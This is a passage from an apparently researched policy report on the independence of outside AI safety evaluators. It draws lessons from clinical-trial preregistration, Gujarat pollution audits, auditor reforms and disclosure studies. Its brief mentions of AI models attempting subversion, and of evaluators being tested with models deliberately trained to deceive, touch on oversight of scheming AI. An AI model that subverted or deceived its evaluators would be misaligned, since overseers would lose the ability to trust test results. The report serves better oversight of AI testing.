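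Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, looked for signs of selective reporting in pre-approval drug trials. If researchers report everything, their results should be spread fairly smoothly around the 5% threshold for statistical significance. Trials without preregistration instead showed a significant jump in the number of results that just passed the threshold, as expected if some researchers adjusted their analyses or didn't report near misses. But sponsors that register their trials may be more careful in other ways, so the pattern doesn't prove that registration makes them more honest.

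### A vague plan does little

Economists have better evidence on whether a plan's detail matters. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They found no meaningful difference between preregistered studies and the rest. But in an earlier version of the paper, they reported that studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. Many economists had registered without a plan, or with one too vague to limit what they did after seeing the data.

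Economists who write a complete plan may be unusually scrupulous and might have avoided p-hacking anyway. Even so, the result is a reason not to count every registration as a safeguard. An AI developer could truthfully announce that it had preregistered all its safety tests even if each entry were a single sentence.

The largest difference comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

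Some of that gap may come from the choice of hypothesis. A psychologist who doubts a famous finding might well test it in a registered report, because the journal will publish the paper even if the finding fails. But the 96% is hard to believe whatever the hypotheses were. Researchers conventionally aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If psychologists had met that standard and reported every result, only about 80% of the results in ordinary papers would have been positive, even if every hypothesis had been true. The same 80% chance would produce roughly the 44% seen in registered reports if about half the hypotheses were true.

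A fairer comparison would match each registered report with an ordinary paper on a similar question. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, built a database of such matches because there was relatively little evidence on whether the format worked as intended.

Registered reports therefore look like the strongest available tool, but the psychologists who used them had volunteered. A company selling a product has more to lose from an unwelcome result than they did, and it can decline to take part.

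### Laws that require results

American law deals with missing results more directly. The sponsor of a trial covered by the law must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within a year of the trial's primary completion date. Most studies in the registry fall outside the law, including the earliest drug trials and trials of behavioural treatments. The FDA can enforce the law, but Oostrom, citing a 2020 investigation by Charles Piller in *Science*, notes that estimated compliance was below 50% and that the government had never imposed a fine.

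Universities have a mixed record of registering trials and reporting the results. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and posted summary results in a registry for 46%. They had made some results public for 81% within five years, counting journal articles, conference abstracts and posters as well as registry postings.

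British universities did far worse in the American registry. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of roughly 1,630 finished trials had no summary results there in October 2020, though some results may have been available in journals or other registries. The researchers counted only four unreported trials that the American law covered. That was probably too few, because a US court had ruled in February 2020 that the law also covered trials from 2007 to 2017. Even so, most of the universities' trials were under no legal duty to post results.

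Stanford's medical school improved its record of reporting trial results without any fines. In *Improving ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*, Patton, Basaca and Brown (2018) describe how the school set up a central office and regularly sent department chairs reports on overdue results. They call the change over the next 17 months a "dramatic turnaround". All three worked at Stanford, so they had an interest in describing the effort as a success. Still, researchers may plausibly respond faster to a department chair who knows whose results are overdue than to a federal penalty that nobody has ever paid.

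### What an entry for an AI test would contain

A registry entry for a commissioned AI test would need more detail than one for a drug trial, because a developer can change its model, the safeguards around it and the evaluator's access from week to week, while a drug stays much the same throughout a trial. The following fields would cover most of the ways a sponsor can influence a result, as described in earlier sections.

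| Field | What the evaluator would record | What readers could then detect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact checkpoint, and whether safeguards are on | A test of a weaker or safer version than the one in use |
| Access | The records, staff and tools available, and for how long | A narrow test presented as a general clearance |
| Claims | The statements that the test could support or refute | A conclusion about something the evaluator didn't test |
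| Threshold | The main score, how to calculate it, and what level counts as dangerous | A scoring rule or threshold chosen after the result |
| Amount of testing | The number of scenarios, runs per scenario and effort on elicitation | A clean result from a small search |
| Stopping rule | When testing ends, and who can end it early | Testing that ended at a convenient moment |
| Terms | Who pays, who may redact or veto, and when the report is due | A missing report, or undisclosed control over its contents |

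The scoring rule deserves the most care. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed only in how METR counted cheating. If METR had chosen one rule in advance, readers would have known which figure was the main result and which were supplementary. METR might have chosen badly, but registration wouldn't have obliged it to defend a bad rule. It could have explained what went wrong, published all three figures and chosen a better rule for the next model.

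A stopping rule matters because results fluctuate as they come in. If researchers check their data five times during a study and stop as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level, their risk of a false positive is about 14%, because each check adds another chance of one. Similarly, a developer that can end a test whenever it likes could stop while the model's danger score happened to be below the threshold, and give the release date as the reason.

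AI tests could also use something like a registered report. Before testing starts, the developer would agree in writing that the evaluator may publish its conclusions whatever they are, with redactions only on grounds listed in the registry entry. By contrast, OpenAI's published contract excerpts require assessors of unreleased models to get written approval for publication once the results are known.

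### A log of tests begun

The simplest part of a registry would be a public list of every outside test that a developer has started. In the earlier example, a model misbehaves in one run in 200, so a test of 100 runs has a 61% chance of finding no misbehavior. A developer that commissions three such tests has a 94% chance of getting at least one clean result, which it could publish without the others. That report alone would mislead readers, but if they could also see all three tests on the list, they would ask about the other two.

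The initial log entry would need only a few facts, such as the names of the developer and evaluator, the subject of the test, the starting date and the date when a report is due. If announcing a test would reveal an unreleased model, the developer could file the entry at once and have the registry publish it when the model is released or after six months, whichever came first. The time limit is necessary because a company might never release the model that did worst.

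OpenAI has already published something similar for its embedded assessments by naming all four assessors before they had finished their work. If one of them never publishes anything, outsiders will know that a report is missing. That has been much harder to tell with ordinary pre-release tests, which the public usually learns about from the system card. But announcing tests is voluntary, so a company can still leave some out.

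### Early attempts in AI research

Preregistration is "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how a model's measured safety changes with its scaffold (the software that gives it instructions and tools). The study identified and registered 29 choices in its own analysis, and found that the scoring method alone could make a scaffold seem to affect safety when it didn't, or reverse the direction of the effect. A developer that is free to choose the scoring method after the tests are run could therefore pick one that gives the conclusion it wants.

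Standards for reporting AI tests have begun to draw on preregistration. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether the people who built an evaluation published a dated plan beforehand. The plan should state what the evaluation will measure, which claims it should support, what access it needs and how its designers will choose or exclude tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, cites the data fields in economists' trial registry. But it covers what a developer should report about a test, and a thorough report can still describe choices the developer made after seeing the scores.

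A few researchers have gone further and registered whole tests. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, exact prompts, passing criteria and judging scripts before any data were collected. If the researchers later found a flaw in a criterion, they left the original file unchanged. Their software also checked the model's identifier after every query and stopped if it had changed. This check is easy to do and protects against accidental substitutions, but it wouldn't stop a developer from deliberately substituting a model, because the developer also supplies the identifier.

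*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a useful method for AI. The researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered a final protocol on 25 March 2026. They also fixed the rules for which future models would qualify. They used the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, for the confirmatory test and five later models for follow-ups. The researchers could not have adjusted their method to suit results from a model they had never used.

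A developer can study its own model long before an evaluator arrives. The evaluator could still register its plan before getting access to the model. The developer could set its danger thresholds before training the model, when it doesn't yet know which thresholds would be convenient.

Plans also change more often than researchers expect. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports 147 logged amendments to its own registered work and four faulty launches that its researchers halted. They kept every negative result and recorded how they checked each amendment. This was honest practice, but few readers would check whether any of the 147 amendments favoured a particular answer. A registry for commissioned tests should separately mark changes the evaluator made after seeing results and changes the developer requested.

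### Can anyone preregister red teaming?

A good red team follows up whatever works, so it can't list its attacks in advance. Forcing it to follow a fixed plan would make it worse at finding faults. It could, however, register how long it will work, how many people it will use, what access they will have and what it will count as a success. If the team then found no faults, a reader could tell whether ten experts had tried for six weeks or two people had tried for an afternoon.

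Preregistration lets evaluators separate exploration from confirmation. Suppose a red team spends a week trying ideas and discovers that a model refuses less often in long conversations. The team registers the method, then tries it on 200 new requests with the final version of the model. The exploratory phase shows that the weakness exists, and the confirmatory phase gives a success rate that readers can compare with the next model's, without the bias of counting only the requests on which the team discovered the attack.

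Registration matters most when a red team finds no problems, because that result may only mean that the team didn't look very hard. It matters much less when the team finds a weakness, since a successful attack proves the weakness exists whether or not anyone planned the attack. An evaluator with little time should therefore register the tests it expects to cite as reassurance, and explore freely in the rest of its testing.

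### Leaks and dangerous details

Publishing test questions in advance could ruin the test, because a developer might train on them, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. The standard solution in computer science is to publish a cryptographic hash of the plan first. A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. Changing even one comma in the plan produces a completely different string, and nobody can work out the plan from the string. The evaluator publishes the plan itself at the end, and anyone can check that it matches the hash.

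Sealing a plan in this way lets an evaluator cheat in a new way, by sealing ten different plans and opening only the one that fits its results. The registry would therefore have to show how many sealed plans belong to each test and set a date for opening all of them. Someone outside the project also has to hold the dated copy. The physics researchers relied on their software's version history and said any tampering would be visible there, but people who control such a history can rewrite it. The researchers preregistering for future models used AsPredicted, an independent website.

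A seal also doesn't hide the questions from the developer once testing starts, because the evaluator usually sends them to the developer's computers. An evaluator that wants to reuse the test on the next model has to withhold some questions or get a binding promise that the developer won't record them.

Some test plans would be dangerous to publish even after the test is over. A list of the steps at which novices fail to make a pathogen, for example, would help someone trying to make one. The danger lies in the tasks, so a registry could still publish the number of tasks, the threshold, the stopping rule and the redaction terms. The full plan could go to a government body with suitable security, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The public would have to trust that body to compare the plan with the report, which is a weaker safeguard than being able to compare them directly but better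 than trusting the sponsor.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research came close to preregistering its work at OpenAI. On 30 September 2026, it proposed that evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. The next day it published the four claims about subversion described earlier, more than six weeks before the pilot was announced. Readers can therefore check whether the final report addresses all four.

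But the claims lack most of what an analysis plan would contain. One is that "strong evaluations and red teaming" suggest no tendency towards subversion, but it includes neither a number of runs nor a definition of "strong". Another is that models never attempted subversion during internal use. That claim is clear, because a single confirmed attempt would refute it. To support it, though, Apollo would have to say what share of the internal records it needs to examine, since searching 1% of them would miss most rare events.

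The claims also don't specify which models and training runs Apollo would assess, which the two organisations later argued about. If both sides had agreed on a registry entry listing the models, checkpoints and dates for widening access, outsiders could have checked who was right. Writing the entry might also have prevented the dispute by bringing up the disagreement earlier.

Apollo probably could publish such an entry. According to its announcement of the pilot, OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. This right would be more valuable if Apollo used it at the start as well as in the final report. By the end, Apollo may be tempted to describe a restriction as less important than it first seemed.

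### Who would make developers take part?

Leading medical journals enforced registration by refusing to publish trials that started in or after July 2005 without being registered. Drug companies badly want to publish in these journals because their sales staff cite the papers to doctors. AI developers publish their own system cards, so no editor can reject them for failing to register a test.

Evaluators could do some of this themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for openness about evaluators' methods, findings and access, and about the broader terms of each evaluation. A registry entry would contain mostly the same information. If the leading evaluators refused any job they couldn't log publicly, a developer would have trouble finding a credible replacement. But an evaluator that didn't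 join them could take the jobs they refused, and the developers most worried about their results would have the most reason to hire it.

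## Which independence rules have changed what inspectors report?

A public log of tests wouldn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Preventing that requires changing how inspectors are chosen, who pays them or who checks their work. Many industries have such rules, but researchers have seldom tested whether the rules change what inspectors report. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in western India, where economists compared inspectors' reports with independent measurements at the same plants.

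### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke, and send their report to the plant and the state pollution board.

The scheme required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, allowed the board to strike off auditors for inaccurate reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the board barely reviewed the reports because it believed they were too inaccurate to use. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

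Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board on 473 plants. They left about half the plants under the old system and moved the rest, chosen at random, to a new one with four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
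- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

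The researchers also had engineers back-check some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without being suspiciously low.

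Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported 29 percentage points more readings within the legal limits than the back-checks found. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points, so false reports of compliance fell by roughly 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms signing up.

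The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' own research network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

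The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which had more to fear from accurate reports. According to the board's own records, when its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in less than 10% of cases when plants were only slightly over the limit.

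### Why nobody can credit one part

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and some parts would make little sense alone.

A higher fee gives an auditor no reason to be honest if nobody checks the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing it, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old price. An auditor who expected no back-checks could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. Back-checks alone would have left plants free to look for lenient auditors. If the board had assigned auditors at random but kept the old price, the auditors still couldn't have afforded to take the samples.

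The rule tying auditors' pay to accuracy began a year later, so there is some separate evidence for it. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system just as the rule took effect. Plants had been getting cleaner until then, so auditors probably became more candid. However, the number of audit firms in the new system also rose from 18 to 27 between the two years, which could have contributed to the jump.

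The evidence for back-checks is more tentative. Auditors working under the old system reported more accurately if someone had recently back-checked one of their plants, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the whole package of rules but weak evidence for any single rule in it. This is inconvenient for people who want to reform AI testing, because a common fund that pays evaluators is easier to set up than a second team that repeats their work. The experiment also didn't test the usual kind of fund, because the researchers raised the money themselves, so the plants in the new system didn't pay for their audits.

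### What happened when governments copied it

Gujarat adopted the main reforms across the state in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random, so that officials can't influence the choice, and plants have paid a fixed price. According to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the experiment, the new scheme also provides for academic experts to recheck the auditors' work. Both J-PAL and 3ie describe the adoption as a success for evidence-based policy, but neither reports whether auditors remained accurate after the experiment ended. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might fade, for example if the people rechecking the auditors' work began to collude with them.

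The reform had unusual political support. 3ie notes that the board, the auditors and the industry all agreed that the old system wasn't working, and that the courts and local activists were already pressing for cleaner air and water. AI developers and their evaluators are less united in thinking that the present arrangement is flawed.

India's national rules of 2025 copied less of the package. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a randomised process will assign projects to auditors, who must have no financial, professional or family links with them. But according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and the rules leave payment to later guidelines. The national scheme could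 therefore strictly ban these ties but still leave auditors under the commercial pressure that corrupted the audits in Gujarat.

### Could AI testing use the same system?

Random assignment works best when many auditors can do the same job. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and all of them measured the same pollutants by standard procedures. AI evaluators are few and specialised. For example, SecureBio tests for biological risks and Apollo Research looks for scheming, so a random draw that swapped their assignments would waste the expertise of both.

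The draw mattered because it stopped plants from choosing their auditors. An outside administrator could likewise stop developers from choosing their evaluators, even with only two or three qualified for a particular test to draw from. If only one were qualified, the developer would still lose the power to replace it with a friendlier or less capable one.

Duflo and colleagues suggest that an authority could assign auditors for longer than a year when they must first get to know a client's books. Longer assignments would also suit embedded assessors, who need time to learn how a company works.

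Back-checks require a true result that can be measured. This is easier in AI testing than in pollution inspection, because a developer can preserve the exact checkpoint that was tested, whereas a chimney's emissions change from day to day. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on that checkpoint or rescore the same transcripts. The developer would have to give the second team the same access as the first.

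A second team can't check a judgement by repeating a measurement. If METR calls a risk "low" and another evaluator calls it "moderate", nobody can measure which is right. Paying evaluators for agreeing with each other would make matters worse, because a red team would lose money for finding a fault that everyone else had missed.

One way to address this is to plant known faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. An administrator could occasionally give an evaluator a model trained to deceive users in certain situations, and record whether the evaluator noticed. Kalkar and colleagues similarly suggest hiding simulated cases among evaluators' routine work to test their skill. Making the planted faults realistic would be hard, and an evaluator that catches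 them may still miss a subtler fault that arose naturally. But the results would give the public a measure of evaluators' accuracy that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation.

AI testing most clearly fails the condition that an authority can assign the evaluator. The Gujarat board was backed by a court order and had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Even so, roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit in a typical year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that the dirtiest plants under the old system were especially likely not to file. Many AI developers can decline to be tested at all. If an administrator assigned strict evaluators only to developers that volunteered, those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason not to volunteer.

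Accurate findings also need consequences. Indian regulators outside Gujarat may struggle to impose them, since Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts on the country's state pollution boards were vacant in 2025. AI developers could likewise ignore honest reports from better-chosen evaluators unless the findings led to consequences such as a delayed release, a required safeguard or bad publicity.

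### Reforms of financial auditing

Companies listed on American stock markets hire private firms to audit their accounts. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. It also put auditors under the supervision of a new non-profit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides which firms may do these audits, inspects samples of their work and can fine them. Companies pay for the board through compulsory fees.

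However, each company still pays its own auditor directly. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew about this reform but knew of none anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

It is hard to tell how much the act improved auditors' reports. Congress changed the rules for the auditors of all public companies, so no randomly chosen group remained under the old rules for comparison. If accounts became more reliable after 2002, the cause may have been the inspections, the limits on consulting, or company directors' fear after the scandals. A company's profit is also harder to check than a smoke reading, which an engineer can simply repeat, because profit depends on estimates such as how many customers will pay their bills.

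A limit on other services would be easy to copy in AI testing, and it would stop an evaluator from selling consulting to the developer it assesses. But it would miss other important conflicts, such as Accenture's contracts with the businesses and governments that use AI. It also requires enough firms that can survive on testing alone. If the main alternative to a diversified company is a small evaluator that depends on three developers for its revenue, the rule replaces one kind of financial dependence with another.

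Inspecting evaluators' work looks more promising, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This body could read an evaluator's notes and the evidence a developer had redacted, then report whether the published conclusion was fair. The board can do this for company accounts because the law gives it access to auditors' work. An AI equivalent would need the same right, since developers' confidentiality agreements would otherwise block its access.

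### Making companies change their auditors

Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission wanted the 2002 reforms to also make companies change their audit firm regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The argument for rotation is that an auditor who knows the job will end anyway has less to lose by annoying the client and less time to befriend its staff. In the factory audits described earlier, auditors reported fewer violations when they had inspected the same factory before, which supports the second point.

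In Gujarat, rotation wasn't enough to prevent misreporting while plants chose their own auditors. Auditors misreported more than a quarter of their readings even though a three-year limit on keeping the same auditor was already in force. A plant that had to change auditors could hire another lenient one, and auditors knew that a reputation for leniency would bring them work elsewhere. Every plant in the study was subject to the limit, so the study can't show whether the reports would have been even worse without it.

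Rotation also has drawbacks that would be serious in AI. A new audit firm knows less about the company than the old one did, and there are so few evaluators that a developer would soon run out of qualified ones. Keeping the same organisation and rotating its staff would be more practical. This would limit friendships between evaluators and the developer's staff while preserving some knowledge of the company, but the organisation would still want to be hired again.

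### JAMA's independent statisticians

In July 2005 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) began publishing industry-sponsored trials only if academic statisticians had analysed the data. Companies' own statisticians had usually done the analysis, and several drug companies had hidden or manipulated unfavourable data. Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues (2010), in *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies*, counted the randomised trials in *JAMA* and two rival journals for three years before and after the change. The table shows how many had any industry funding or free supplies, and their share of each journal's trials.

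| Journal | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 107 (60%) | 63 (47%) |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 155 (60%) | 196 (71%) |
| *The Lancet* | 106 (53%) | 129 (61%) |

*JAMA* published almost exactly as many trials without industry support as before, so the fall was confined to the trials the rule covered. The obvious explanation, which Wager and colleagues favour, is that companies took their trials to journals with looser requirements. There were also rumours of a boycott when the rule began. If so, the rule may have given *JAMA*'s readers some protection, but it did very little for doctors who read all three journals.

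The breakdown by type of funding doesn't fit the boycott explanation well. Trials that companies funded entirely fell by only a fifth, from 49 to 39. Trials with shared funding fell from 23 to 5, and trials for which a company supplied only drugs or equipment fell from 35 to 19, even though academics usually analysed both kinds already. Either some researchers misunderstood the rule or something else at *JAMA* changed too.

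Wager and colleagues counted papers and didn't examine whether the published analyses became more accurate. JAMA dropped the rule in 2013. American Medical News' *JAMA changes editorial policy on trial-data analysis* (2013) quotes the journal's editor, Howard Bauchner, as saying that in his two years as editor the academic analyses had not typically led to "meaningful changes" in the results. No other major journal had adopted the rule.

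Bauchner's observation has two possible explanations. Perhaps company statisticians were already doing honest work, which would fit the evidence that sponsored trials do as well as others on the usual checks. Or the rule may have deterred companies from sending *JAMA* trials that would not hold up under independent analysis. *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*, a review of research on how people plan and run trials, cites the argument that independent analysis "creates a strong incentive for honest behaviour". If that is right, the rule could be working even when independent analysis leads to no corrections. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have had to reanalyse the trials that went to other journals.

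The rule couldn't have corrected a weak comparator or an overly healthy group of patients either, because the company made those choices before the statisticians received the data. An AI equivalent would have the same limit, because a second team could rescore an evaluator's transcripts fairly cheaply but couldn't supply results from tests the developer hadn't allowed. A rule like *JAMA*'s also works only if everyone who can reject a study adopts it, and nobody can reject a system card that a developer publishes itself.

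### Paying from a common pool

The Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects health, is an example of pooled funding in medical research. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly, although they often want different answers. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, both independently of the sponsors. Kalkar and colleagues offer the institute as one of several models for AI testing. Their comparison covers its funding and governance, but not whether its findings are less biased than those of research paid for by one side.

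Oostrom's study of psychiatric drug trials suggests that pooled funding could help, since drugs looked better in company-funded trials than in independent ones. But she compared company funding with other funding, and a pool that companies pay into has features of both. Researchers paid from the pool might be as independent as those at a university, or they might worry that the contributors will cut the budget if too many results are unwelcome.

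That worry depends on whether the payments are compulsory. Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses an irrevocable trust to fund the board that hears appeals against its decisions to remove posts. Meta initially put in $130 million to cover six years, so it couldn't punish an unwelcome ruling by withholding the next payment. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. A voluntary fund for AI testing would have the same problem, made worse by the small number of contributors. If four developers contributed equally and an evaluator offended one of them, the fund could lose 25% of its income.

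A pool also protects evaluators only if the contributors don't choose who receives the money. In Britain, the financial regulator can order a bank to pay for an independent review, and can either appoint the reviewer itself or let the bank do so. When the regulator appoints the reviewer, it gets much of the benefit of a pool without having to create one.

### Telling readers about the conflict

Disclosure is the most common rule because it costs little and nobody has to give up any money. Developers can keep choosing and paying their evaluators as long as they disclose it. The rule therefore relies on readers to correct for the bias, and researchers have tested whether doctors do so.

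In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American doctors to read summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary named a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health or nobody as the funder. MM+M, a trade magazine, reports that the doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug when the summary disclosed company funding. According to NEJM, they had more confidence in the stronger trials. But Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that they downgraded industry-funded research by a similar amount whether its quality was high or low.

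Discounting all sponsored trials equally makes some sense, because the Cochrane review found that the usual quality checks miss most of the difference between sponsored trials and others. But it gives sponsors little reason to run better trials, since the sponsorship label reduces trust by the same amount however good the trial is. Halving one's willingness to prescribe also seems excessive for a bias that accounts for perhaps a fifth of favourable results.

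Other experiments found that doctors hardly react to funding disclosures. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues showed 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a fictitious antipsychotic trial. Those who saw that a company had paid for it rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, and those who saw no funder rated it at 4.76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the same psychiatrists strongly agreed that drug companies can influence results. They rated the trial 0.8 points less credible when the new drug beat the old one. A trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also found no evidence that disclosure greatly affected their confidence.

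The results may differ partly because the doctors were comparing different things. Some of Kesselheim's summaries named a respected public funder, whereas the Dutch psychiatrists read summaries that named either a company or no funder. Those who saw no funder may have assumed that a company had paid for the trial, since it tested a new drug. The Dutch summary also described a trial with obvious flaws, such as a lack of blinding, so the psychiatrists may have trusted it too little for the funding to make much difference.

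Readers do react to more serious conflicts. In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, 50 hospital clinicians found an antidepressant study far less credible when they learned that its authors had financial ties to the company and that a ghostwriter had been involved. The clinicians learned both facts together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the financial ties mattered on their own.

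All these experiments studied readers, so they can't show whether disclosure changes what inspectors report. Disclosure could make evaluators more careful, because critics know where to look for bias, or less careful, if staff feel they have done their duty by warning everybody.

Someone who distrusts a paid evaluation of an AI model will rarely find a second evaluation of the same checkpoint, and has no good way to judge how much to discount the first. In medicine, doctors can often look for an independent trial of the same drug when they distrust a sponsored one.

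## What protection do current AI standards, contracts and laws give?

Readers can't easily correct for a sponsor's influence on an AI test, so rules that limit the influence beforehand are more useful than disclosure afterwards. Evaluators have written a shared standard, developers have published policies, and a few governments have passed laws. Almost all of these rules let the developer choose its evaluator.

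### The evaluators' own standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for calling a test independent, with a checklist for the evaluator to complete. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page, and METR's staff contributed to the standard, so evaluators wrote the rules for judging their own independence. They probably understand the work better than anyone else, but they had a reason to write rules they could meet.

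The clause on control requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A developer's own subsidiary would fail this test, but an ordinary fee for one job probably wouldn't count as control. The clause is weak because it covers only control that is exercised. A developer that can end an evaluator's access may never need to do so, because the evaluator knows the developer could. Under the Institute of Medicine committee's definition, that power is enough to create a conflict of interest.

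AEF-1 deals with lesser ties mainly through disclosure. The evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", including any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The checklist's question about simultaneous employment covers jobs with the developer and with its direct competitors.

The AI Evaluator Forum lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of the standard. METR used the checklist in its report on four developers in early 2026 and again in its autumn assessment of Anthropic's research. All three are evaluators, who can promise to disclose their ties. This limits what the standard can achieve, because only a developer can promise to grant access or to accept bad news without punishing anyone.

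### What the checklist misses

Bak-Coleman published a detailed criticism of AEF-1 on 3 December 2026. He thinks the standard is full of loopholes that other fields closed long ago. Medical researchers have been writing conflict-of-interest policies for decades, but nearly all of the standard's 39 references are about AI, and about a third cite its own contributors.

His simplest objection is that the employment question has no look-back period, so an evaluator who left the developer last month can truthfully answer "No". The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could copy that rule in one sentence and add a second question about job talks. The Forum's defenders could reply that the general disclosure clause already covers such cases, and METR did disclose its assessor's job talks. But a checklist should still ask about the most obvious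 conflicts, because it is meant to catch what people forget or would prefer not to mention.

Bak-Coleman also objects that the control clause covers only the developer under test. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaking the clause, as long as the evaluator disclosed OpenAI's stake. American heart associations are stricter with the experts who write their treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a company whose product competes with one the guideline covers may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule, under which someone with shares in a rival developer might explain a technical point to the team but take no part in writing the conclusions.

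Bak-Coleman illustrates the weak rules on family and donors with an invented evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister. A charity set up by one of the developer's investors funds the evaluator's work, and the developer offers him a much better job during the test. According to Bak-Coleman, none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this. It is easy to ask about the sister's shares but harder to ask about the donor's, because an evaluator may not know what its donors own. The evaluator could at least ask its largest donors about their holdings in AI companies and publish their answers or refusals.

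The invented evaluator also worries that the developer won't invite him back if his report is critical. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address this. He is right, but no conflict-of-interest form could address it, because disclosing the temptation to soften a report doesn't remove it. The developer would have to give up some of its power, for instance by promising the evaluator the same access to its next three models whatever the first report concluded.

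After his first article, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, which led him to write the second. AEF-1 was a fair answer to the suggestion that evaluators had no rules, but it doesn't answer his objections to the rules themselves.

### The open letter of September 2026

The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators, published on 18 September, asks for more than AEF-1 does and directs its demands at developers. It says frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that assess them, or have "other significant commercial business" with them. It also says evaluators should not accept payment or any other reward that depends on their findings.

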